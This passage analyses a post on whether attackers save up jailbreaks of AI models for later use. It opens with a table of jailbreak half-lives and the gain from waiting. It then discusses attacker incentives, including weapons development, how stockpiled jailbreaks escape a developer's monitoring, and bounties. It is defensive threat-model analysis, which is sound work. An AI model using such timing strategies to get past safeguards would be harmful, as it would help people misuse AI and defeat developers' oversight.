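| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of six months, the attacker gains only about 20% by waiting, and impatience or a small risk of arrest could easily cancel out that gain. The incentive to wait is much stronger if the jailbreak will probably last a year or more. According to the post, vulnerabilities in ordinary software often stay secret for years, with a median of about five in one estimate, but jailbreaks may not last nearly as long because developers retrain and replace AI models so often.

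The model doesn't account for the attacker having to try a saved jailbreak on a new AI model to find out whether it works, and each attempt gives the developer a chance to notice. The model also treats the attack as a single event. That may fit someone who wants to steal money in one afternoon, but a novice building a weapon would need the jailbreak for months and could lose it at any point.

Waiting could be more attractive in biology for a different reason. The post assumes that the value of a jailbreak rises steadily, but help with a weapon may be worth almost nothing until a model can get someone through the whole project. Until then, an attacker would gain almost nothing by using the jailbreak, even if it will probably stop working soon. The post also suggests that some skilled people have not yet tried to jailbreak models because today's models are too weak for their purposes. These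 people would be missing from production data as well, and might appear only after a more capable model came out.

The post offers no direct evidence that anyone is saving jailbreaks, though its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are. If so, a developer could see no successful attacks on one model and several on the next, even if the safeguards had not weakened. Bounties can draw out some of these jailbreaks by making them worth more today, but only from people willing to sell to the developer.
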